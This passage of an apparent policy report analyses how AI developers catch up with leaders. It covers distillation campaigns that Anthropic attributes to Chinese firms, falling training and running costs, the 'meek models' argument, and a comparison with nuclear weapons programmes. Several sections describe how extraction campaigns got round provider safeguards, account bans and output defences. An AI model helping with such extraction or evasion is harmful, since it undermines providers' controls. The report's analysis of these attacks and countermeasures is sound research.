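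Xian's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 around Fable. Moonshot could still have done a last round of training on Fable's answers, since that could fit into two weeks and Fable had first come out in June. It could also have used older Claude models for much longer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, supports that account better than Kratsios's. It attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, but describes the company as extracting reasoning mainly from Opus, the tier below Fable. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Z.ai.

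#### The September figures

Anthropic's September report covers more companies and much larger volumes than its February report. The daily averages below are each total divided by the length of the period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
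| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The companies mostly got access to Claude through resellers that use false identities or stolen credentials, and some bought records of other people's conversations with it. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returning its answers as their own, and saving some of those answers for training.

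The same month, three American agencies said in a joint warning that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

Only Anthropic can see its own logs, and it competes with all of these companies. It also uses the accusations to defend chip export controls. It argues that distilling at this scale takes advanced chips, which seems right, since a student as large as K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is expensive to train whatever the data costs. It also argues that followers' progress does not show that the controls have failed if much of that progress came from American models. That depends on how much the followers gained, which we can't tell from the number of exchanges, because some only served customers and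 others went into testing or writing software.

### What copying cannot do

Imitation training rewards a student model for matching its teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, so it doesn't train the student to surpass the teacher. Filtering the teacher's outputs loosens this limit a little. If the teacher solves a problem in two of five attempts and the follower keeps only those two, the student may learn to solve it more reliably than the teacher. But if the teacher never solves a problem, there is no correct solution to copy. This fits Gan's assumption that spillovers fade to nothing as the gap closes.

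To get further than training on a leader's outputs allows, a follower needs to do its own reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks people who explain Chinese progress mainly by distillation overlook the simulated tasks that reinforcement learning requires. Ho also expects that followers will have to build the infrastructure and do the training themselves.

But the leader's model can help with that work, so the two are hard to separate. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which provides the reward signal for reinforcement learning. In September it said that Z.ai had used Claude to write tasks, supply solutions and score training data, and that Alibaba had used it to help build training environments. Such help speeds up a follower's own research, and it can continue after the follower's model matches the leader's, because judging an answer is often easier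 than producing it.

A follower that chooses its prompts with particular tests in mind can also end up with a narrow model. Ho warns that distilled models may score well on the benchmarks their developers focused on and worse elsewhere. This could partly explain why open-weight models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones.

#### Kimi K3's weak cyber scores

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation explains why K3 did so much better on general tests than on developing exploits. Claude's safeguards block advanced offensive hacking requests, so training data collected from its answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few exploits. The UK and US institutes that tested K3 had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured skills that a distiller could hardly have copied through the public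 service.

This is a hypothesis, and Anthropic's own research is evidence against it. Anthropic found that distilling a frontier model can help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber skills even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. K3's result also has simpler possible explanations. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, or exploit development may be one of the last skills a follower acquires.

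According to Anthropic, Z.ai set out to extract cyber skills from American models before releasing GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits, which K3 could not. That fits the idea that a student model needs examples of a skill to acquire it. But Z.ai had also written its own hacking challenges to teach these skills, so GLM-5.3 may have learned them through practice. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train the same student model with and without the cyber examples.

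### Why access policy sets the speed

A follower needs access to a model to distil it, and Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its equally restricted successor, Mythos 5. By contrast, when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

After that, collecting the data is quick. The estimates for MiniMax imply about 7,700 tokens per exchange, so the 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 would take roughly 520,000 exchanges. Alibaba's accounts, which peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, could have collected that many in about four hours. Training and testing then take far longer. So a leader that withdraws a model a month after release stops further collection, but followers keep the answers they have already saved.

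Withholding the newest model also does not fully prevent followers from training on a leader's outputs. A follower six months behind can still learn from any released model that is better than its own, including other companies' models. Z.ai first tried to extract cyber skills from Fable and gave up after the safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to the best model of another American company, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. One leader's strict policy delays followers only a little if they can get the same skill from a rival with a looser policy.

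### Countermeasures

Anthropic looks for signs of large-scale extraction in its traffic, such as many accounts sending variations of the same prompt. It bans those accounts, asks suspicious customers to verify their identity and shares its findings with other companies. Bans have not stopped determined followers. When Anthropic shut down a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. The exchanges in the September table total about 190 million, up from 16 million in February, although better detection may account for some of the increase.

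Another approach is to make the outputs less useful for training. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning, and Fable 5.1 limits how new customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation, which makes the full reasoning harder to extract. *The Distillation Game* found that a student model learned less from summaries than from full reasoning but still improved noticeably, so publishing summaries instead slows distillation without preventing it.

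Researchers are also trying to alter the visible reasoning so that it stays useful to readers but teaches a student model less. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes one such method but acknowledges that changing outputs may not be enough unless the provider also controls access and monitors behaviour. Watermarks, which are statistical patterns hidden in a model's text, may help a company show afterwards that a rival trained on its outputs, but they do not prevent the training.

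Laboratory results for such defences can be misleading. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* points out that researchers in related fields have repeatedly tested defences against attackers who do not adapt, and that others have then broken those defences using attackers who do. It recommends stating how many requests the attacker can make and how many different prompts it has, because changing these can reverse the conclusion about whether a defence works. If Anthropic's figures are right, a realistic attacker can make more than 100 million requests, far more than most academic researchers could afford to simulate.

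A leader has a weak legal case against followers who train on its outputs. Experts quoted by Shen say that copyright does not protect a model's output, so a leader mostly has to rely on its terms of service and on laws against fraud and stolen credentials, which are hard to enforce against a company in another country. A bill called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was introduced in the US House of Representatives in April 2026 (cited in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, 2026). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plans would frighten Chinese developers.

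None of these measures has an estimate of how many months it adds to a lead. If distillation supplied half of all spillovers, an assumption made only for illustration, blocking it completely would halve δ in Gan's model. In the earlier example, halving δ delayed when the follower reached the leader's present level by only 2.6 months. Partial blocking would cause a shorter delay, as would blocking that began after the follower had collected what it needed.

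## The falling cost of reaching a given capability

Even a follower that never trains on a leader's outputs can wait until it can afford to reproduce the leader's past results. Training a program to label pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to chips that do more calculations per dollar each year and better algorithms that need fewer calculations for the same result.

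### Cheaper chips

Epoch AI (2026) finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing the total computing performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar doubled about every two years.

Better chips alone would not help a poorer follower much. If the compute a dollar buys grows 49% a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would wait almost six years before it could buy as much compute as the leader can now.

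### Better algorithms and data

Algorithms seem to improve much faster than chips, but nobody knows how much faster. The simplest way to measure the rate is to choose a capability level, find the least training compute needed to reach it at successive dates, and see how quickly that amount falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, used this method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The median rate across capability levels was 16× a year, and the weighted average was 60×, which would halve the compute requirement every two months.

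With so few models to compare, this method can produce absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that reduction were repeated every month for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of about 240 million.

Other researchers fit a statistical model of how capability depends on compute and time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses data from two of Meta's Llama families, excluding distilled models, to estimate gains of about 4× to 8× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses an older estimate of 2× to 6×.

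Anson Ho reviewed the evidence on algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Most central estimates were between 3× and 20× a year, with error ranges from about 1.1× to 300×. Ho's best guess was 10×, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. He noted that one of his own earlier papers assumed all labs have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is clearly false and could have badly distorted its result.

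#### Whether the gains depend on scale

These estimates mostly assume that a better algorithm saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs, which may not be true. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that halves the compute needed at around 10¹⁵ calculations but cuts it a thousandfold at 10²⁵.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most past efficiency gains grew with the amount of compute used. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. A modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues to 10²³ calculations, the advantage is over 20,000-fold. Nearly all of this comes from the transformer itself and from DeepMind's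 2022 finding about how to balance a model's size with its training data. The innovations that helped equally at every scale improved efficiency less than tenfold in total.

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson's team modified a small version of GPT-2 with three improvements that work at any scale, which cut the compute it needed by a factor of about 3.5. The transformer, by contrast, may cut compute by a factor of 10 to 50 in large runs.

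If so, algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones. But Ho is not fully convinced. The largest of the experiments used about 10¹⁸ calculations, so the 20,000-fold figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. Models had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms do not explain well. Ho thinks better training data accounts for much of the progress. At a rate of 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their algorithms do not look different enough to explain that.

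Efficiency methods that work best at scale are less useful to an individual or a university than to a company with a tenth of the leader's budget, which can still train large models. According to Josephson, DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for the final run of a Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek benefited most from methods that work best at scale.

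### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

Pilz and colleagues combine chips and algorithms into one relationship between money and performance. A developer spends i dollars on training compute. The function f_h converts dollars into calculations, and f_a converts calculations into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips and algorithms improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because more developers can afford that level. The same budget also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect.

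They illustrate this with a company that spends heavily on training, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first, none of them can train a model with some dangerous ability, "Capability X". After one round of improvements the large company can, and after another the smaller company can. Eventually the individual can too, although by then the large company's models are far beyond Capability X.

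A restriction on Capability X becomes less effective as X gets cheaper to reach, even if the leader stays just as far ahead. The leader keeps its position by reaching new capabilities, which doesn't make X more expensive for followers. If the leader's new methods become public, X gets even cheaper.

In practice, leaders also increase their budgets, which widens their advantage at the frontier. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, over 20 times the $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year, compared with 3× for OpenAI.

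### How long a smaller budget delays a follower

A simple formula estimates the wait. Suppose the leader spends C dollars to reach a capability and the cost of reaching it falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, the cost is C/rᵗ. The follower starts with 1/k of the leader's original budget, and its budget grows by a factor of g each year, so after t years it has Cgᵗ/k. It can afford the capability when these are equal, which happens after

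t = ln k / (ln r + ln g)

years. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's original budget (k = 10) and the cost falls threefold each year (r = 3), it waits 2.1 years on a flat budget (g = 1). If its budget triples every year (g = 3), it waits about 1.05 years.

The cost of reaching a given capability now appears to be falling faster than threefold a year. Multiplying Epoch AI's annual figure of 1.49× for chips by Ho's best guess of 10× for algorithms and data gives a yearly fall of about 15-fold (r ≈ 15). The table shows the delay for a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's budget, across Ho's range of estimates.

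| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Yearly fall in total cost (r) | Delay on a flat budget | Delay if the budget triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3× | 25 months | 13 months |
| 3× | 4.5× | 18 months | 11 months |
| 10× | 15× | 10 months | 7 months |
| 50× | 75× | 6 months | 5 months |

The seven months in the third row is close to the lags researchers measured in 2026. This only weakly supports an r of 15, because other rows fit almost as well and real followers also save compute through distillation.

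The delay grows slowly as the follower's budget gets smaller. If r is 15 and the follower's budget stays flat, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget waits 10 months, one with a hundredth waits 20 months, and one with a thousandth waits 31 months. A restriction that permanently halved a follower's budget would add only about three months to the delay, or about two if the budget still tripled every year.

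The formula also shows how a leader can pull further ahead while a restriction fails to keep a given capability from the follower. If the leader triples its spending every year and the follower's budget stays flat, the follower still matches the leader's current capability in 10 months. For the capability the leader reaches a year from now, the lag is 15 months from when the leader reaches it, and the lag keeps growing by about five months a year.

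The formula assumes that followers benefit from all the progress in chips and algorithms. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, so a follower's r may be lower than the leader's. If followers' algorithms and data improved by only about 3.2× a year instead of 10×, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the wait on a flat budget would rise from 10 months to 18. If secrecy did slow followers this much, it could delay them longer than halving their budget would.

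The formula also leaves out the time needed to build a data centre, run experiments and train the model, so a follower may be able to afford a capability months before achieving it.

### The cost of running a model

Training costs determine who can build a model, but once a developer publishes the weights, everyone else only needs to run it. Running costs are falling quickly too. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. The price of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing.

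In January 2025, an OpenAI o3 model could score 75% on the GPQA science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. The economist Alex Tabarrok cites this example in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) and argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because frontier models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. But lower prices also help attackers, so this is less reassuring for anyone trying to keep a capability scarce than it may be for investors in the leading companies.

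Some of the fall may reflect companies cutting their profit margins. To separate this from technical progress, *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at open-weight models, which face more price competition because any company can host them. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it attributes a fall of about 3× a year to algorithms, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. This estimate is for running models, so it does not contradict Ho's higher guess for training them.

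#### Frontier performance on a gaming computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a single high-end gaming chip, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 (under $2,500), matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters scored 53 on an Artificial Analysis index in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 when it came out the previous December.

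Epoch warned that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* repeated the finding in December 2025, but its data end in August. If the same lag applied to cyber skills, a model running on a gaming computer would match Mythos Preview sometime between October 2026 and April 2027. That is a big assumption, because the open-weight models closest to Mythos are much larger than those in Epoch's comparison, and skills such as developing exploits may be harder to fit into a small model than the ability to answer science questions.

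More recent evidence suggests that small models kept improving. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined over 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri, a researcher at RAND, also estimated the compute needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases. Ten Nvidia V100s, an older chip available on eBay, would be enough for any of them and cost a few thousand dollars in total.

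Puri's estimates assume models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which may not be able to carry out every campaign well. If they can, compute limits will not stop these attacks. Ordinary uses such as speech transcription and protein research need more compute than the attacks do, so a limit low enough to block the attacks would also block legitimate work.

### Do modest budgets eventually match the best?

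So far, the leader has stayed ahead by spending more, but in some fields extra spending eventually stops helping. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the richest AI company can now hardly do better at this task than a student with a laptop. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling and note that followers can catch up with a leader that has reached it.

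In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), the MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that something similar may happen to language models. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Loss falls as compute grows, but each reduction takes many times more compute than the last.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI: Why "Meek," Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance* (2026) summarises an example in which two developers each start with $1,000 for training compute. One increases its budget 3.6× a year, while the other, the "meek" developer, keeps spending $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, but its extra spending brings smaller and smaller improvements, so the difference in loss shrinks towards zero and users would eventually struggle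 to tell the two models apart.

The difference in loss at time t is

ΔL = A(aᵗC₀)^(−α) − A(bᵗC₀)^(−α)

where C₀ is the compute both developers start with, and A and α are constants. The meek developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year from better chips and algorithms. The richer developer's grows by a larger factor, b, because it also spends more. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference between them must disappear too.

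Gundlach and his colleagues acknowledge that their argument may not hold if developers find new ways to train models, or if models learn from synthetic data and go beyond imitating people. It may also fail in adversarial settings such as competitive games, where a small advantage can matter a lot.

#### Two measures of the same progress

In July 2026 the same three researchers and two others revised the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026). They show that whether meek models catch up depends on how people measure performance. If the measure has a ceiling, as a test score does at 100%, the gap always closes in the end. If it has no ceiling, the gap usually stays open or keeps growing. The exception is a measure that rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

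The paper illustrates this with METR's data on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Two developers start level in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. For both, chips improve by 1.36× a year and algorithms by 2.8×. The frontier developer also triples its spending every year, while the "meek" developer keeps its budget the same. The table compares task length, which has no ceiling, with the chance of completing a one-hour task, which cannot exceed 100%. Its figures follow from the paper's formulas and constants.

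| Years after the start | Task length at 50% success, frontier | Task length at 50% success, meek | Success on a one-hour task, frontier | Success on a one-hour task, meek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 80 minutes | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 12 | 154,000 hours | 250 hours | Over 99.9% | 99% |

After 12 years, the two models are almost equally good at one-hour tasks, but the frontier model can complete tasks about 600 times as long as the other model can. Fogelson and colleagues stress that these are stylised estimates, not forecasts. They use a seven-month doubling time for task length, and recent progress has been faster than that.

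The two measures diverge because long tasks have many steps, and one error can ruin the whole task. A model that makes an error on 2% of steps has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without one. At an error rate of 1%, it has the same chance of completing about 69, so raising accuracy on each step by one percentage point doubles the length of the tasks it can do.

In chess, for example, an engine running on any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion. More compute therefore hardly improves an engine's chances against a human, though it can still help the engine beat other engines.

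#### What this means for a dangerous capability

Even on a measure without a ceiling, a meek model eventually reaches any fixed level. In the table, the frontier model can complete 11-hour tasks after four years, and the meek model can do so about 3.3 years later. The budget formula gives the same answer, because the leader is then spending 81 times as much as the follower and r is 3.8. If r were 15, the lag would be about 20 months. The dispute about convergence therefore mainly concerns whether leaders keep an advantage at the frontier, and hardly affects how long they can keep others from a particular capability.

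Some dangers depend mainly on whether a model reaches a fixed level of capability. Fogelson and colleagues mention models that can reliably reproduce a software vulnerability or guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Improvement beyond that level may add relatively little to the harm. As long as followers' chips and algorithms keep improving, limits on compute (such as chip export controls) can delay access to these capabilities but not prevent it permanently.

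Other dangers have no obvious limit, such as how many targets an attacker can hit or how well it adapts to an active defender. A leader could use its better models to defend against these, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even an excellent protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The budget required may also be a weak barrier in biology, since training the original AlphaFold took only about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3.

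## Catch-up in nuclear weapons

Countries have been catching up with one another in nuclear weapons for eighty years, compared with only a few years for AI developers. A first bomb is also a fixed-capability target in Toner's sense.

The table shows when the first five nuclear powers tested a fission bomb, which gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, and a thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb, which also fuses light atoms and can be far more powerful. The start dates are approximate and come from MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

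| Country | Programme start | First fission test | Start to test | Lag behind the US | First thermonuclear test | Lag behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | July 1945 | 3 years | None | November 1952 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | 4.1 years | August 1953 | 0.8 years |
| Britain | 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years | 7.2 years | November 1957 | 5 years |
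| France | 1955 | February 1960 | 5 years | 14.6 years | August 1968 | 15.8 years |
| China | About 1955 | October 1964 | 9 years | 19.3 years | June 1967 | 14.6 years |

The fission lags necessarily rise from row to row because the countries appear in the order in which they succeeded. The time from start to test is a better guide to how hard it was to catch up. Every follower took longer than the United States, although they all knew that a bomb could work.

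Most of each country's lag behind the United States came from starting late. The Soviet Union started three years after the United States and took one year longer, for a total lag of four years. Britain lagged by seven years, having started five years after the United States and taken two years longer. France and China both started thirteen years after the United States. France took two years longer than the United States, for a lag of fifteen years, and China took six years longer, for a lag of nineteen.

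For most of these followers, the lag was shorter for the thermonuclear bomb than for the fission bomb. By then these countries already had the materials, plants and teams. The Soviet lag fell from four years to nine months, or to three years if measured to November 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb similar to the American one. China overtook France, going from a fission bomb to a thermonuclear one in 32 months, compared with more than seven years for the United States.

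### What the Soviet Union gained from the American project

Soviet leaders knew about the bomb long before they made a serious effort to build one. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet programme, says a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report in October 1941. The report concluded that a bomb could be built within a few years. Moscow did nothing with it at first, because the German army was approaching and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trick.

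American secrecy also gave the Soviet Union a clue. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics, correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

Stalin approved a research project that September, but it stayed small. In May 1945, its leaders asked for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory. According to a summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders were well informed about the American project but felt no urgency, even shortly before the first American test.

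Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria and made the bomb a national priority, as Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* recounts. By 1951 the project involved over 600,000 people. Stalin's scientists already believed a bomb could be built, so proof of feasibility mattered mainly because it persuaded him to fund the work. If the demonstration had come a year later, the Soviet test would probably have come later too, perhaps by almost a year.

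#### The Smyth report and the spies

In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. Dennis notes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the report covered the uranium bomb much more fully than the plutonium bomb, the kind the Soviet Union tested first. The report was mainly useful for showing which routes had worked. MacKenzie writes that the report and the intelligence gave Soviet scientists the confidence to try fewer approaches in parallel. That would have saved effort, though not necessarily much time.

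Spies gave the Soviet Union more detail. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in June 1945. The newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (November 1950) quotes the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who thought Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates that all the Western spies together saved it about two years.

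Yulii Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, said his team still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He had an interest in saying so. In Physics Today, Holloway described a bitter dispute in 1990s Russia over whether scientists or spies deserved the credit. But the scientists had a practical reason to repeat the work, because they could not be sure Fuchs's information was reliable.

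The hydrogen bomb gives a rough check on how much the spies mattered. The review in The New York Review of Books says that Soviet designers had no useful intelligence for it and that Fuchs's information was misleading. The Soviets still trailed the United States by less time than they had with the fission bomb. Experience and existing facilities seem to have made up for the lack of intelligence.

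#### Uranium and plants

The Soviet Union had a description of the bomb three years before it had a reactor that could make the plutonium for it. Its first experimental reactor started in December 1946, four years after the American one, and its production reactor started in June 1948. The United States took 31 months to get from its first reactor to its first test and the Soviet Union took 32, so the Soviet project was still four years behind when it tested a bomb, despite all the information it had.

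Espionage may still have saved a year or two, because without it the design might not have been ready when the plutonium was. But once the design was available, more documents could not have shortened the wait for plutonium by much.

Uranium was the Soviet Union's first obstacle. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that in August 1945 the country did not know where it would find enough. Soviet scientists had located 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, which they thought saved them a year on the experimental reactor. American forces had removed 1,000 tons from an area that was about to become part of the Soviet zone.

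General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, tried to keep the world's uranium in Western hands, and in December 1945 he claimed to control about 90% of the uranium and thorium supply. But in 1946 the Soviet Union found large deposits in its zone of Germany. Once uranium became a priority, prospectors found it in places nobody had thought to look. About half of the 600,000 people in the 1951 figures were mining or prospecting, and another third were in construction.

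Groves's attempt is an early example of a supply control that worked only until the follower found a substitute. It probably caused some of the four-year lag, but not all of it, because the Soviet Union also had to build an industry in a country devastated by war.

American experts overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, one 1946 estimate was that the Soviet Union would need five years, until 1951. In 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton thought it would need until at least 1952, and said he would not be surprised if it took until 1970. The test came two years later than Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific head, had originally aimed for.

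### Britain after the McMahon Act

In 1946 the US Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain by passing the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and British research had helped persuade the Americans that a bomb was possible.

Britain started its own programme in 1947 and set out to copy the American plutonium bomb. Its scientists had left their written records at Los Alamos, so they compiled a manual from memory. MacKenzie reports that Fuchs was particularly helpful, because spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work.

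This saved less than they had hoped. The team knew the main components but only partly knew how to make them, and had to repeat experiments whose results were in the American files. In 1944, planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. Excluding industrial workers, the programme employed over 5,000 people by early 1952, more than 1,000 of them on weapons.

The McMahon Act could keep documents in America and stop new information from reaching Britain, but it could not erase what people remembered. Nobody knows how much of Britain's seven-year lag the Act caused, because other parts of the British government were slow to release skilled staff and Britain had less money for producing plutonium than either superpower. The Act applied to an ally, while the Soviet Union, the main rival, already had a detailed description of the bomb and tested one three years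 before Britain did.

### France and China

Britain's success in turn encouraged France. Hiroshima had already proved that a bomb was possible, but many people in France still thought that only a superpower could build one. MacKenzie writes that the British test of October 1952 undermined this belief. The French government committed itself to a weapon in 1954.

The Soviet Union, already a nuclear power, helped China for a while. In 1957 it promised China a prototype bomb, but it later broke the promise, and in 1960 it withdrew its experts. By then it had supplied a reactor and plans for a uranium plant, and had trained thousands of Chinese engineers. Losing Soviet help may have delayed China, but the engineers kept their training, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

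### Later programmes took longer

The political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, found that later nuclear weapons programmes took longer and succeeded less often than early ones, even though knowledge had spread and technology had improved. All seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten countries have started since, and only three had succeeded when he wrote, after an average of about 17 years.

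MacKenzie's dates give nearly the same average for the early group, 6.7 years, but suggest that the slowdown began before 1970. The five countries in the table averaged just over five years, while Israel and India, which started in about 1957 and 1964, took ten or eleven years.

Hymans blames management for the difficulties of later nuclear projects. Nuclear projects need large numbers of skilled people who cooperate, report problems honestly and make technical decisions on technical grounds. Early projects mostly let their scientists work this way, even under Stalin. Many later ones were in countries where political leaders could easily interfere, and the more the leaders wanted a bomb, the more they interfered.

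Iraq is his main example. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who controlled the programme, asked the head of one team how long it would take to get a machine running. The team head thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid, and he was told to do it in 45 days. The machine was built in a hurry and broke on its first test. Iraq spent about $1 billion over ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium. Libya bought equipment from the Pakistani smuggler A. Q. Khan, and inspectors later found much of it still in its crates.

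Wealth does not explain why some countries' nuclear weapons projects succeeded and others failed. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), Hymans calculates that countries whose projects failed were richer at the start, with an average income of $5,520 per person, compared with $3,773 for those that succeeded. He attributes only part of the slowdown in nuclear weapons projects to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because inspections and export controls were weak until the 1990s and the slowdown began at least 20 years earlier.

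China seems to contradict Hymans, since it built the bomb while poor and in political turmoil. Hymans replies that the project's leader, General Nie Rongzhen, protected his experts from politics and finished three years ahead of schedule. If the project had finished on schedule, Mao's Cultural Revolution would have begun before the test and might have wrecked the programme.

The explanation for this trend is less certain than the trend itself. The 17-year average is based on three successes. Hymans admits that the quality of a state's institutions is hard to measure, and researchers may judge a project's management as bad because the project failed. According to MacKenzie, every programme since China's has also been covert. Secrecy makes it harder to buy equipment, recruit people and run tests, so international disapproval could have slowed later programmes even when inspectors were easy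 to fool.

### Kemp's case against supply controls

Governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling exports of the equipment needed to enrich uranium. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that these controls have become much less effective because nearly every country can now build a basic gas centrifuge, the machine most often used for enrichment, without foreign help.

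In *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp shows that enriching uranium for a bomb takes far fewer resources than it once did. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people at its peak and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant big enough for one bomb a year needed only a few dozen people, and such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

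Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he found 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with few technical or human resources. The technology had not changed for decades, while the countries' abilities had grown. Kemp said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s.

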